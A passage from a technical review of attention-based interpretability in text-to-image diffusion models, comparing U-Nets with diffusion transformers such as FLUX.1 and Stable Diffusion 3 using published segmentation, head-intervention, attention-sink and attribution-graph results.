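5. **Particular heads serve particular concepts, and do so throughout denoising.** Weakening the most relevant heads removes a concept sooner in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. The stability across steps is a result from version 1.4.
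6. **Averaging only the relevant heads gives better maps.** The evidence is a gain of about two points for animals in Stable Diffusion 1.4.
7. **A concept depends on a small share of what the heads write.** Removing 15 to 20 per cent of the components eliminated concepts in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and removing 20 per cent suppressed nudity incompletely in version 1.4.
8. **Removing a word shifts attention in specific heads.** Maliha and Hougen report this for Stable Diffusion's U-Net, and a repetition elsewhere would need to separate the heads' response from changes in the encoder and the image.

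## Can word-to-region maps be read from diffusion transformers?

DAAM's central result, that a word's attention map marks its object, also holds in diffusion transformers with joint attention. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 both yield usable maps, but extracting them takes more care than in a U-Net. A joint attention layer mixes the cross-attention that DAAM uses with three other kinds of attention. The words' vectors also change from block to block, so the maps for "dog" in block 2 and block 20 come from different vectors.

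### Four kinds of attention in one layer

For a picture 1,024 pixels wide, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium works with 4,096 image positions and 333 text tokens, 77 from its CLIP encoders and 256 from T5. Each of these 4,429 tokens has a query and a key, so the attention scores form a square matrix with 4,429 rows and columns. With the image tokens (I) placed before the text tokens (T), it divides into four parts:

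$$QK^{T} = \begin{bmatrix} Q_I K_I^{T} & Q_I K_T^{T} \\ Q_T K_I^{T} & Q_T K_T^{T} \end{bmatrix}$$

| Part | What attends to what | Share of the matrix | Counterpart in a U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-image | Patches to patches | 85.5% | Self-attention |
| Image-to-text | Patches to words | 7.0% | Cross-attention |
| Text-to-image | Words to patches | 7.0% | None |
| Text-to-text | Words to words | 0.6% | None |

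These names put the query first, as *Seg4Diff* (2025) does. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) names the parts after the direction in which information flows, so its "text-to-image" is the table's image-to-text. Despite their seemingly opposed labels, both papers recommend locating words with the part in which patches attend to words.

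The reason is that the softmax makes each row add up to one. Suppose the sky fills 2,000 patches. In the text-to-image part, the word "sky" has one row to divide among all of them, so each patch gets at most 1/2,000 on average. A small bird covers fewer patches, so it could look far brighter on its own map. In the image-to-text part, every patch has its own row, so each patch of sky can give half its attention to "sky" regardless of the other patches. Shin and colleagues compared both parts against automatically generated object outlines and found that image-to-text was more accurate in most blocks of FLUX.1-dev.

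They also found that image-to-image attention captures layout and geometry, much as self-attention does in a U-Net, and that tokens in text-to-text attention attend mainly to themselves.

The amount of attention the text receives seems to vary between models. In Stable Diffusion 3, *Seg4Diff* found that image patches attended to the text far more than its small number of tokens would suggest. In FLUX.1-dev, *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* found that attention in the double-stream blocks stayed mostly within the text or within the image. Flow from text to image was strongest in the single-stream blocks and during the first three denoising steps. The two studies calculate attention differently and used only 50 and 10 prompts respectively, so the contrast is only suggestive.

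### How the picture changes the words

Every denoising step starts again from the text encoder's vector for "dog". In the first block, the "dog" token attends to patches and to other words, and the layer adds a mixture of their value vectors to its own:

$$x_{\text{dog}} \leftarrow x_{\text{dog}} + g\,W_O\left(\sum_{\text{patches } j} a_j v_j + \sum_{\text{words } k} a_k v_k\right)$$

Here a is an attention weight, v is a value vector, W_O is the layer's output matrix, and g is a scaling factor that depends on the denoising step. A small feed-forward network then changes the vector. The next block computes the key for "dog" from the result, so this key depends on the picture. The first sum doesn't exist in a U-Net.

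*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, from May 2026, tested whether the change carries usable information. The researchers gave FLUX.1-dev prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and recorded the key vectors for each object's word in all 1,368 attention heads. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the key alone whether the object would appear in the finished picture. They used two automatic detectors to label the pictures and kept only cases on which both agreed. They also balanced the data so that each object was present as often as it was absent, because otherwise a classifier could have succeeded by learning which objects FLUX.1 often leaves out.

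In the early layers the classifiers did little better than guessing. In the middle layers the best reached 91.0 per cent accuracy, and 300 heads exceeded 80 per cent. The validation set had only 168 samples, and picking the best of so many heads inflates the top score, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain 300 heads above 80 per cent. At first nearly all the classifiers predicted that the object was absent, and their predictions shifted towards presence as it took shape.

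So a prompt word's vector midway through FLUX.1 carries information about whether its object has appeared in the image yet. When Stable Diffusion left out giraffes or zebras, Tang and colleagues could look for signs of the problem only in the overlap between two words' maps. In an MM-DiT, researchers can also look in the word vectors.

### Concept tokens that leave the picture alone

Because of these changes, an MM-DiT has no ready-made key for a word outside the prompt, and adding the word to the prompt would change the picture. ConceptAttention, the method of Helbling and colleagues, solves this with extra tokens that take in information from the image and give none back. It needs no training and works as follows:

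1. The user chooses some single-token concepts, such as "dragon", "sky" and "grass", whether or not they are in the prompt. T5 encodes each separately.
2. In each double-stream block, the concept tokens get queries, keys and values from the matrices that the model already uses for the prompt.
3. The concept tokens attend to the image patches and to one another. The patches and the prompt's tokens attend only to themselves and each other, exactly as before, so the picture doesn't change.
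4. The block updates the concept vectors with the same remaining operations that it applies to prompt words and passes them to the next block.
5. For each patch, the method compares the patch's attention output with that of every concept and turns the scores into shares with a softmax. It then averages these shares over blocks.

With x for the image, c for the concepts and o for attention outputs, steps 3 and 5 are

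$$o_c = \mathrm{softmax}\left(q_c\,[k_x; k_c]^{T}\right)[v_x; v_c], \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(o_x\, o_c^{T}\right)$$

A token's attention output is a sum of value vectors, weighted by attention. An image patch showing a dragon and the token "dragon" score highly if their outputs contain similar content, even if neither attended much to the other. The map therefore shows the similarity between attention outputs, whereas DAAM shows attention weights.

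Each concept's map also depends on the other concepts in the list. If a patch scores 3 for "dog", 2 for "grass" and 0 for "sky", the shares are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Without "grass" in the list, the share for "dog" rises to 0.95. Leaving the background out of the list therefore inflates the foreground's share.

Helbling and colleagues tested variants of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs that mostly show one central object. The full method scored an mIoU of 71.0. Concept tokens that attended only to the image scored 62.0, and tokens that attended only to one another scored 34.9, slightly less than tokens with no attention at all (35.7). Helbling and colleagues hypothesise that letting concept tokens attend to one another helps by pushing their vectors apart. Replacing the attention outputs with raw attention scores lowered the result to 59.9, and using value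 vectors lowered it to 29.7.

ConceptAttention has no direct equivalent in a U-Net. A cross-attention layer computes queries only for image positions, so words have no attention output to compare with the image's. The method transfers more easily to newer models. The published version of the paper by Helbling and colleagues reports that it works for several popular image models, and *MMDiff* (2026) uses the same one-way tokens, with concepts as general as "object" and "background", to guide segmentation.

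### How accurate are the maps?

The main comparison of U-Nets and FLUX.1 comes from the same paper. Helbling and colleagues encoded real photographs, added noise and passed them through FLUX.1[schnell], the fast version of FLUX.1. The photographs came from two standard collections, ImageNet-Segmentation and PascalVOC. From PascalVOC they took 930 photographs with a single class of object and 1,449 that could contain several. For comparison, they ran DAAM on two U-Nets and a range of attribution methods on two image-recognition models, CLIP and DINO. The table gives mIoU and mAP (mean average precision). To compute mIoU, they split each map into object and background at its mean value. The mAP score measures how well a map ranks object patches above background patches, without a fixed threshold. For the last column, they assigned each patch to the concept with the highest score.

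| Method | Model | ImageNet mIoU | ImageNet mAP | VOC, one class, mIoU | VOC, one class, mAP | VOC, several classes, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | CLIP | 32.9 | 55.7 | 31.4 | 52.9 | – |
| Partial-LRP | CLIP | 57.9 | 84.7 | 51.4 | 84.9 | – |
| Rollout | CLIP | 55.4 | 84.8 | 51.3 | 85.3 | – |
| Raw attention | CLIP | 46.4 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 83.6 | – |
| GradCAM | CLIP | 40.8 | 71.6 | 44.9 | 76.8 | – |
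| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 81.6 | 56.2 | 84.8 | 38.1 |
| TransInterp | CLIP | 62.0 | 86.0 | 57.1 | 86.7 | – |
| Raw attention | DINO | 69.4 | 86.1 | 64.3 | 88.9 | – |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 78.0 | 45.0 | 83.0 | – |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 88.3 | 11.0 |
| Raw attention | FLUX.1 | 59.9 | 87.2 | 54.8 | 89.1 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 | 71.0 | 90.5 | 76.5 | 90.2 | 51.4 |

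On ImageNet-Segmentation, the two U-Nets, Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, score 17 points apart, while SDXL and raw FLUX.1 attention score less than 5 points apart. Raw FLUX.1 attention scores above Stable Diffusion 2 but below SDXL, so whether joint attention seems to give better maps depends on which U-Net it is compared with. Changing how the maps are read from FLUX.1 shifts the score by 11 points, more than switching from SDXL to FLUX.1 does.

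This dataset does little to test the link between words and regions. DINO has no text input, yet its attention scores 69.4, almost level with ConceptAttention, because finding the one prominent object is enough. Photographs with several classes are a harder test, and on them the order of SDXL and raw FLUX.1 reverses. SDXL scores 11.0, raw FLUX.1 27.0 and ConceptAttention 51.4. The rule for choosing the winning word may lower DAAM's score, since DAAM was built to compare each word's map with its own maximum and some words attract more attention everywhere. The reversal may therefore be due as much to the scoring as to the models.

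The size of ConceptAttention's lead also depends on the metric. It beats DAAM on SDXL by 6.5 points of mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation and 20.5 on single-class PascalVOC, but by less than 2 points of mAP on either dataset. All three methods for the larger generators rank patches almost equally well. ConceptAttention's main advantage on single objects is that thresholding its maps at the mean cleanly separates the object from the background.

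The 59.9 figure may also understate FLUX.1's performance, because Helbling and colleagues calculated the raw scores from the prompt's queries and the image's keys, which is the text-to-image direction. DAAM uses the opposite direction, which Shin and colleagues found more accurate in FLUX.1.

These numbers support a modest form of transfer, in that attention in two U-Nets and an MM-DiT contains enough information to locate a named object. We can't tell from them what joint attention contributes, because the models also differ in training data, text encoders and size, from under 1 billion parameters in Stable Diffusion 2 to about 12 billion in FLUX.1. The test also used photographs that none of the models had generated, and Helbling and colleagues chose a noise level halfway through the schedule because segmentation worked best there. The results therefore don't establish that a model uses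 the same attention to draw a dog from a prompt as it does to locate one in a noisy photograph.

ConceptAttention's maps are even weaker evidence than DAAM's of what caused part of an image, because ConceptAttention's tokens cannot affect the image. Its map for "grass" shows where FLUX.1 represents something grass-like, even if no word in the prompt asked for grass. DAAM's weights, by contrast, are part of the computation that produced the image. ConceptAttention's higher segmentation score therefore makes it the better tool for finding objects, but it may not better explain how the prompt affected the image.

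### Where in the network to look

Tang and colleagues got their best regions from Stable Diffusion by pooling every layer, but this works less well with raw attention weights in an MM-DiT. Shin and colleagues generated images from 100 prompts, outlined the objects automatically, and ranked the blocks of four models by how closely each block's image-to-text maps matched the outlines. Using only the best five blocks removed much of the noise.

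| Model | Number of blocks | Best five after smoothing the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 24 | 7, 8, 5, 4, 9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 24 | 7, 9, 8, 5, 10 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 38 | 18, 21, 20, 24, 16 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57 | 18, 17, 12, 14, 11 |

The very first blocks and the late ones gave noisy maps in all four models. Shin and colleagues saw no other strong pattern common to the models, whereas in U-Nets the downsampling layers consistently give noisier maps than the upsampling layers. Larger models had noisier maps, although these still matched words to the right regions. Smoothing the maps changed the ranking of blocks considerably in the two larger models and hardly at all in the two smaller ones, so some of the noisy blocks contained useful information.

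*Seg4Diff* identified similar layers with a different method: layer 9 in Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and layers 12 and 17 in FLUX.1-dev. It gave the model noisy photographs, each with a prompt listing the classes in the picture, such as "car mountain sky water". It then averaged the image-to-text weights over the heads of a single layer and assigned each patch to the class with the highest weight. This avoids part of the dilution problem in joint attention, because within one head all the words at a patch share the same denominator, so image tokens can't change how the words rank.

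The resulting mIoU scores appear below beside two methods built on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | Pascal VOC | COCO-Object | Pascal Context | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSegmenter, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 66.4 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 24.2 | 12.4 |
| iSeg, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 82.9 | 57.3 | 39.2 | 24.2 | 24.8 |
| Single layer, Stable Diffusion 3 | 89.2 | 62.0 | 49.0 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
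| Single layer, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 86.1 | 57.8 | 43.4 | 30.7 | 23.8 |
| Single layer, FLUX.1-dev | 83.1 | 50.6 | 38.2 | 23.9 | 17.1 |

Diffusion transformers do not always have sharper maps than the older systems. Stable Diffusion 3 beats both older systems on all five datasets with unrefined maps from a single layer. But the older system iSeg, which repeatedly sharpens its maps with self-attention, matches FLUX.1 on Pascal VOC and beats it on the other four datasets. FLUX.1 is also the weakest of the three MM-DiTs despite being the largest, which fits Shin and colleagues' observation about noise.

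To test whether layer 9 matters for generation, the same study blurred the image-to-text attention weights across neighbouring text tokens, one layer at a time. This kept each patch's total attention to the text the same but partly removed the distinction between adjacent words. Blurring layer 9 of Stable Diffusion 3 produced pictures unrelated to the prompt, while blurring other layers did minor damage and left the content mostly intact.

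This is much better evidence than a segmentation score because it concerns images the model was generating. It shows that the layer with the best maps is also one through which the prompt strongly affects the image, but it doesn't quite show that the maps are the reason. Layer 9's text value vectors also have unusually large norms, so any disturbance of its text attention would have a large effect, however good its maps were.

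When the same model received a prompt consisting entirely of padding, individual padding tokens still attended to coherent regions, with different tokens covering different objects or parts. A token with no meaning of its own can therefore have a neat attention map. Before attributing a boat-shaped region to the word "boat", a researcher would need to check the maps for padding tokens in the same run.

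### Copying attention from one picture to another

In Stable Diffusion, copying self-attention maps was the better way to preserve a picture's layout. Shin and colleagues tried the equivalent in an MM-DiT by copying parts of the attention matrix from a run prompted with a dancing bear into a run with an empty prompt. Copying only the image-to-image part preserved most of the layout and geometry. The text-to-text part made almost no difference, and copying the whole matrix came closest to the original picture.

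Copying the whole matrix can direct patches to the wrong words when the second prompt contains different words. T5 splits "panda" into three tokens but keeps "dragon" as one, so replacing one with the other shifts every later word by two positions, and the copied weights no longer line up. Hertz and colleagues handled such cases by explicitly matching the two prompts, which becomes difficult when the prompts have little in common. Shin and colleagues instead copied only the image queries and keys, not the text ones, during the first fifth of the denoising steps. This worked in six MM-DiTs, including two versions that need only four steps.

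Attention among image positions therefore controls layout in both families, though the editing method had to change. MasaCtrl, a method for Stable Diffusion, can alter a subject's form, such as its pose, while preserving its identity. Shin and colleagues tried several ways of modifying the corresponding attention in MM-DiTs but could not reproduce this reliably. Image-to-image attention resembles self-attention in what it preserves, but apparently can't replace it in every procedure.

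### Do specialised heads reappear?

Heads in MM-DiTs differ in what they respond to. *Seg4Diff* shows that in layer 9 of Stable Diffusion 3, separate heads pick out the ears and the legs of a bear, while the average over heads covers the whole animal. The paper shows this division by parts in a few examples. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, Park and colleagues instead found heads that respond to a category of concept, such as materials or animals, across many pictures.

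The heads that carry information about missing objects have had a stricter test. For each of the 300 best heads in FLUX.1-dev, *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* calculated the average difference between the keys of absent and present objects. The researchers then added it to the key of each requested object during the first 15 of 30 denoising steps. This pushed the keys further towards "absent" and made the objects appear more often. They infer that the model responds to a stronger signal of omission by drawing the object. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures for prompts with two and six objects.

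| Change to the object's keys | Two objects | Six objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 18 |
| Towards "absent", 300 best heads | 92 | 40 |
| Towards "absent", all 1,368 heads | 90 | 32 |
| Towards "absent", 300 random heads | 82 | 17 |
| Towards "absent", 300 worst heads | 81 | 15 |
| Towards "present", 300 best heads | 72 | 2 |
| Random direction, 300 best heads | 84 | 30 |

The choice of heads matters, since the same change has almost no effect in the 300 worst heads. Direction matters too, but a random push to the best heads still raises the six-object score from 18 to 30, so some of the benefit must come from disturbing these heads in any direction. The effect is also specific to the word. Changing the key of a missing object made it appear in 70 of 100 failed pictures, while changing the keys of objects already present made it appear in 14.

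Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed the same pattern more weakly, with scores rising from 82 to 89 for two objects and from 24 to 35 for six. In this model, the information was in the T5 tokens, and classifiers trained on the CLIP tokens did poorly in nearly every head. Yet *Seg4Diff* switched T5 off in Stable Diffusion 3 and obtained its accurate maps from CLIP tokens alone. The two models differ, but these results suggest that a token can locate an object well without carrying much information about whether the model has drawn it successfully.

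Attention heads thus specialise in a general sense in diffusion transformers too, and in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 this specialisation causally affects the picture. But these heads respond to the absence of many different objects, so they aren't counterparts of the material or animal heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Looking for counterparts would mean repeating the scoring by Park and colleagues, which requires keys for words outside the prompt. One-way concept tokens could supply these keys, because they have a key in every head of every double-stream block and leave the picture unchanged. Weakening the highest-scoring heads would then show whether copper disappears from a copper object as early in FLUX.1 as it did in Stable Diffusion.

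## Does high attention show that a token matters to the picture?

DAAM and most later attention maps from diffusion transformers rest on the assumption that if a patch gives the word "dog" a high attention weight, then "dog" helped to shape that patch. This can be wrong because a token with a high weight may add almost nothing to the attention layer's output. Even when the token does add something, later layers may leave that contribution unused, transform it or reverse it.

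### Weight and contribution

Attention contribution, the measure that Zarei and colleagues used to find a concept's blocks, takes in a token's value vector as well as its weight. With a for the weight and v W_O for the output vector (the value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix), token k's contribution at one image position, over all heads h, is

$$\text{contribution}_k = \left\lVert \sum_h a_k^h\, v_k^h\, W_O^h \right\rVert$$

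Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their output vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 3. Their contributions have lengths of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. The first token looks nine times as important on an attention map, but it contributes less than a third as much. Heads can also cancel each other out. If another head adds an opposite vector of length 0.30 for the second token, that token's total contribution is zero, but DAAM would still add up its weights from both heads.

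*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) developed this measure for language models. In BERT, an early transformer, the marker that separates two passages receives very high weights but contributes little. Its weight and the length of its vector have a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely offset each other. This fits the idea that a head attends to the marker when there is nothing useful to collect. In a German-to-English translation model, matching words across the two languages by contribution instead of weight reduced the error rate in the best layer from 29.8 to 25.0 per cent.

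Heat maps are affected less than the example suggests. Within one head, a token's output vector is the same at every image position, so switching from weights to contributions changes the brightness of a word's map but not its shape. DAAM sets its threshold relative to each word's maximum, so the region from a single head would stay the same. The shape can change when many heads are pooled, because heads with longer output vectors then count for more. However, a brighter map for "dog" than for "grass" is weak evidence that "dog" contributed more.

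Even a large contribution to one layer need not change a model's output, and researchers in language processing have disputed whether attention explains predictions at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. They found that attention weights agreed only modestly with other measures of a word's importance; for film reviews, their rank correlation with gradient-based scores was 0.37. Very different weights could also produce almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model learns its weights together with its other parts, so substituting weights by hand for one review at a time does not provide an alternative explanation of how the model works. They trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, but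 the resulting weights were poor guides to the text. A simple classifier scored 0.70 on film reviews with these weights, compared with 0.91 with the original weights and 0.86 with equal ones. They argued that attention provides an explanation, but not the only one. In Jain and Wallace's tests, the correlation of 0.37 rose to about 0.65 when each word's vector contained information about that word alone. This result is particularly relevant to image generators because their text encoders mix neighbouring words into each vector, much as the recurrent networks did.

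### Removing the tokens with the most attention

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested the inference directly in Stable Diffusion 3. They looked for attention sinks, tokens that receive far more attention than their meaning would explain. For each head, layer and denoising step, they averaged the attention that token j received from all N tokens in the sequence,

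$$m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}$$

and treated the k tokens with the highest averages as the sinks. They repeated this at every step because no fixed position would do. The first token in the sequence, a common sink in language models, was the top sink less than 0.2 per cent of the time. In layer 12, the top token received 9.5 per cent of all attention on average, about 420 times an equal share among 4,429 tokens. Of 48,000 recorded sinks, all but one were text tokens. Wu and Summa note that their measure favours text, since most of the tokens doing the attending are image patches.

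They suppressed tokens in two ways. The score route subtracts 10,000 from a token's attention scores before the softmax, which reduces its weights to zero. The value route leaves the weights unchanged and replaces the token's value vector, for example with zeros. The score route also raises the weights of the other tokens, because the weights must add up to one. For example, if a patch gives a sink a weight of 0.6 and "dog" a weight of 0.1, removing the sink by the score route raises "dog" to 0.25, while setting the sink's value to zero leaves "dog" at 0.1. The score route can therefore alter a picture even if the sink itself contributed nothing.

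The main experiment used the score route on 553 prompts from GenEval, with the same seed for the original and altered pictures. The table shows how the CLIP-T and HPS-v2 scores changed, and the LPIPS distance between the original and altered pictures. CLIP-T measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and unaltered pictures scored about 0.33. HPS-v2 is a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer. LPIPS measures visual difference and is zero for identical pictures.

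| Sinks removed in each head | Change in CLIP-T | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one, layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.19 |
| Top one, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.24 |
| Top five, layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.31 |

Alignment with the text did not fall, as all three changes in CLIP-T were within the 0.002 margin that Wu and Summa treat as no practical difference. Removing the top five sinks lowered the HPS-v2 score by less than 1 per cent, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). However, the pictures changed noticeably in layout, colour and viewpoint.

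Wu and Summa tested whether removing any token would have the same effect. Using 64 prompts, they masked either the top sink or a random token in all heads of layer 12. Masking the sink changed the picture about six times as much as masking a random token (LPIPS of 0.347 against 0.053). With five tokens masked, the ratio was about four (0.436 against 0.104).

This comparison matches the number of tokens but not the amount of attention they receive. A sink receives far more attention than a typical token, so masking it redistributes far more weight. The type of token also matters. A random draw from the whole sequence would be mostly image patches, and in a separate test, masking only image sinks gave an LPIPS of 0.037, while masking only text sinks gave 0.160. The sixfold difference in the first comparison therefore shows that the most-attended tokens affect the picture, but some of it may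 arise because they are text.

Heavier masking lowered preference scores. When Wu and Summa removed ten sinks, HPS-v2 fell by 0.005 more than under random masking, and with 50 the gap was 0.020. They found no reliable fall in CLIP-T even at 50. But with only 64 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.008 to +0.004, so a loss of up to four times their margin remains possible.

The main result also held in SDXL, a U-Net. Wu and Summa removed sinks from the middle block on 100 prompts, and CLIP-T changed by +0.0004 for self-attention and −0.0003 for cross-attention. The pictures changed less than in Stable Diffusion 3, with LPIPS values of 0.045 and 0.077.

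The value route has weaker support. Wu and Summa tested it on 32 prompts and again found no decline in alignment, but they seem to have applied it to the first token in the sequence, which was almost never the real sink. The reduction in attention they report for these tests, about 44,000-fold, matches their figure for that token.

### How much could the scores miss?

CLIP-T compares one vector for the whole prompt with one vector for the whole picture, so a picture with four apples instead of five, or with two objects' colours swapped, can score almost as well as a correct one. GenEval's own scoring system uses object detectors to catch such mistakes, but Wu and Summa used only its prompts. They added a check with a model that answers questions about pictures, and that score changed by only +0.0001. They limit their claim to alignment as these automatic scores measure it, and say that detecting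 subtle errors of composition may need object detectors or human judges. They also say that HPS-v2 approximates human preference but does not replace a human study.

Li and colleagues did use GenEval's scoring when they removed three frequent sinks from FLUX.1 throughout denoising. The score fell from 67.1 to 64.8, but on DPG-Bench, which has longer prompts, it rose from 83.7 to 84.2. Sinks thus seem largely dispensable in FLUX.1 too, unlike in the autoregressive Infinity. However, CLIP-T might miss a loss as small as the one on GenEval.

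Wu and Summa removed sinks only from layers 6, 12 and 18 of Stable Diffusion 3. *Seg4Diff* found that the prompt has its strongest effect in layer 9, where blurring the attention to text produced pictures unrelated to the prompt. Removing the top sink in layer 9 would be a harder test of whether sinks matter to the picture.

Wu and Summa identify sinks by ranking tokens by the total attention they receive, whereas DAAM shows which parts of the image attend to a given word. A start marker that every patch attends to equally could therefore be the top sink and still have a completely flat heat map.

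Wu and Summa don't say whether the text tokens that act as sinks are padding, markers or words from the prompt. This affects how to interpret the result, because removing empty padding should do no harm, but an end marker can hold much of a prompt's meaning, as it does in Stable Diffusion 2.

Their experiment therefore undermines the rule that a token with high attention must matter to the picture's meaning. It doesn't refute DAAM, because it doesn't test whether the map for "dog" marks the dog or whether attention to "dog" helped to draw it. A direct test would set the value of "dog" to zero only at the patches its map highlights, then compare the result with removing an equal contribution from the same word at other patches.

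### What attention maps leave out

After each attention operation, every token passes separately through a small feed-forward network, or MLP. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP transforms what has arrived, and an attention map shows nothing of that second stage. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur and colleagues traced information through these networks in FLUX.1[schnell]:

1. They trained a transcoder for the text and image MLPs in each of the first 16 double-stream blocks, making 32 in all. A transcoder is a much wider network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few of its 49,152 features at a time. Many features have a recognisable subject, such as cat eyes, red areas or the word "left".
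2. They ran FLUX.1[schnell] on a prompt and, for one denoising step, held the attention weights and the scaling factors in its normalisation layers at their recorded values. With the set of active features also fixed, the links between features become linear.
3. They chose a target feature and worked backwards to calculate how much each earlier feature had added to it or subtracted from it. The result is an attribution graph.
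4. They strengthened, weakened or reversed features from the graph during generation and examined the finished pictures.

The attribution from a source feature to the target is

$$A = z\,(g \odot \gamma)^{T} d$$

where z is how active the source feature is, d is the vector it writes, γ is the MLP's scaling factor, and g is the gradient of the target with respect to the point where that vector enters. The gradient takes in every route to the target, including the attention weights, value matrices and output matrices along the way. This extends the idea of an attention contribution across many layers. It also has a sign. Attention weights and vector lengths can never be negative, but an attribution can, so a graph can show one feature suppressing another.

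The graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they show what passes through attention but not why the model attended there. Each graph explains one feature at one denoising step, not a whole picture. For image features, the named sources account for only 46 per cent of the target's value, and error terms account for another 30 per cent. The graphs also leave out FLUX.1's last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks.

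### Testing the graphs on pictures

Mazur and colleagues ran ten intervention experiments on sets of prompts and had people label 4,099 of the resulting items. Annotators saw the prompt, the original picture and the altered one, but did not know which change had produced it. They chose from a fixed list of labels. Five experiments had three annotators each, whose pairwise agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.71 to 0.80. The other five, including those on colour and negation, had one annotator each.

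| Change to the features | Outcome | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress text features for "cat" in the first two of four steps | Cat disappears | 72.2% | 0% in the last two steps |
| Suppress context features for a bat | Shape remains, identity is lost | 87.5% | 27.1% when suppressing the concept features |
| Suppress dog features and reverse a feature that holds back cats | Dog becomes a cat | 36.1% | 2.8% when suppressing dog features alone |
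| Suppress a red feature and three sources from its graph | Object takes the requested colour | 82.1% | 56.2% when suppressing the red feature alone |
| Strengthen emptiness features for "a room without a cat" | Cat is absent | 12.5% | 8.75% with no change |

The first result is a problem for heat maps that give every denoising step equal weight. In FLUX.1[schnell], the text features for "cat" determine whether the image contains a cat only during the first half of the run. Attention to "cat" in a late step could still brighten its heat map, even though suppressing those features then would leave the cat in place.

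Words can also influence a picture by keeping something out of it. One text feature responds to "dog" and has negative links to features for cats, an influence that an attention map for "dog" can't show. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 attempts, and suppressing the dog features alone did so once. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36 attempts. Mazur and colleagues note that the combined test also used different strengths, so it doesn't completely isolate this feature's effect.

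The bat experiment separated an object's form from its associations. The concept features respond to the words "baseball bat", and suppressing them often replaced the bat with something else, such as a ball. The context features respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove", and suppressing them tended to leave a plain wooden stick. This is the least certain of the labelled results. When a vision-language model judged the same pictures, it still classified many of the sticks as bats, and the rate fell from 87.5 to 37.5 per cent, though it remained higher than the rate for the concept features.

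The text tokens for the prompt "a room without a cat" carried information that had little effect on the picture. A feature for emptiness responded to "without", but the cat usually still appeared. Strengthening this and related features barely helped. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures.

The colour experiment tested whether graphs find better features than simpler methods do. It used prompts such as "a white stop sign", where FLUX.1[schnell] tends to give the object its usual red. Every method suppressed the same red feature plus three others. Choosing the three from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1 per cent of pictures, against 76.7 per cent for features that tended to be active together with the red one. That gap is not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features ruined the object less often, in 13.8 per cent of pictures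 against 21.7 per cent, but it destroyed the object in all 30 attempts at a blue strawberry.

Mazur and colleagues selected these cases after inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, keeping those that suggested a testable hypothesis. The success rates therefore show that some graphs identify real causes, but not how often a graph would do so for a randomly chosen prompt.

### Which results recurred in other models

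Mazur and colleagues also tested two of the findings, the shift from prompt to image during denoising and the colour result, in FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using new transcoders for each. They measured the shift as the share of attribution from image tokens, for 20 target features at matching noise levels. For all three models, the colour figures below are based on a vision-language model's labels and cover only cases where the unaltered picture had the usual red.

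| | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution from image tokens, first step | 10.1% | 22.1% | 8.5% |
| Attribution from image tokens, last step compared | 94.6% | 93.9% | 63.9% |
| Requested colour, features from the graph | 79.3% | 81.9% | 65.7% |
| Requested colour, features active together | 72.1% | 62.7% | 41.4% |
| Object destroyed, features from the graph | 13.5% | 7.2% | 33.3% |
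| Object destroyed, features active together | 18.0% | 31.3% | 57.6% |

FLUX.1[dev] has the same architecture as FLUX.1[schnell] but uses 50 denoising steps instead of four. Its results closely match those of FLUX.1[schnell], which shows that the four-step schedule does not cause the shift. The match is weaker evidence about models with a different design.

The finding broadly held in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but the shift was weaker and the colour intervention destroyed a third of the objects. The attribution also came from at least partly different sources. Late in denoising, 17.2 per cent of it still came directly from the text encoders' vectors, compared with about 1 per cent in the two FLUX models. For targets in layer 12, most of the links from image features began in layers 4 to 9 and almost none in the first two layers, where many began in FLUX.1[dev].

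Mazur and colleagues repeated only one of the ten intervention experiments, the one on colour. The results on the suppressor, the bat and the early removal of the cat therefore come only from FLUX.1[schnell].

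## Are styles, objects and facts controlled from the same layers in different models?

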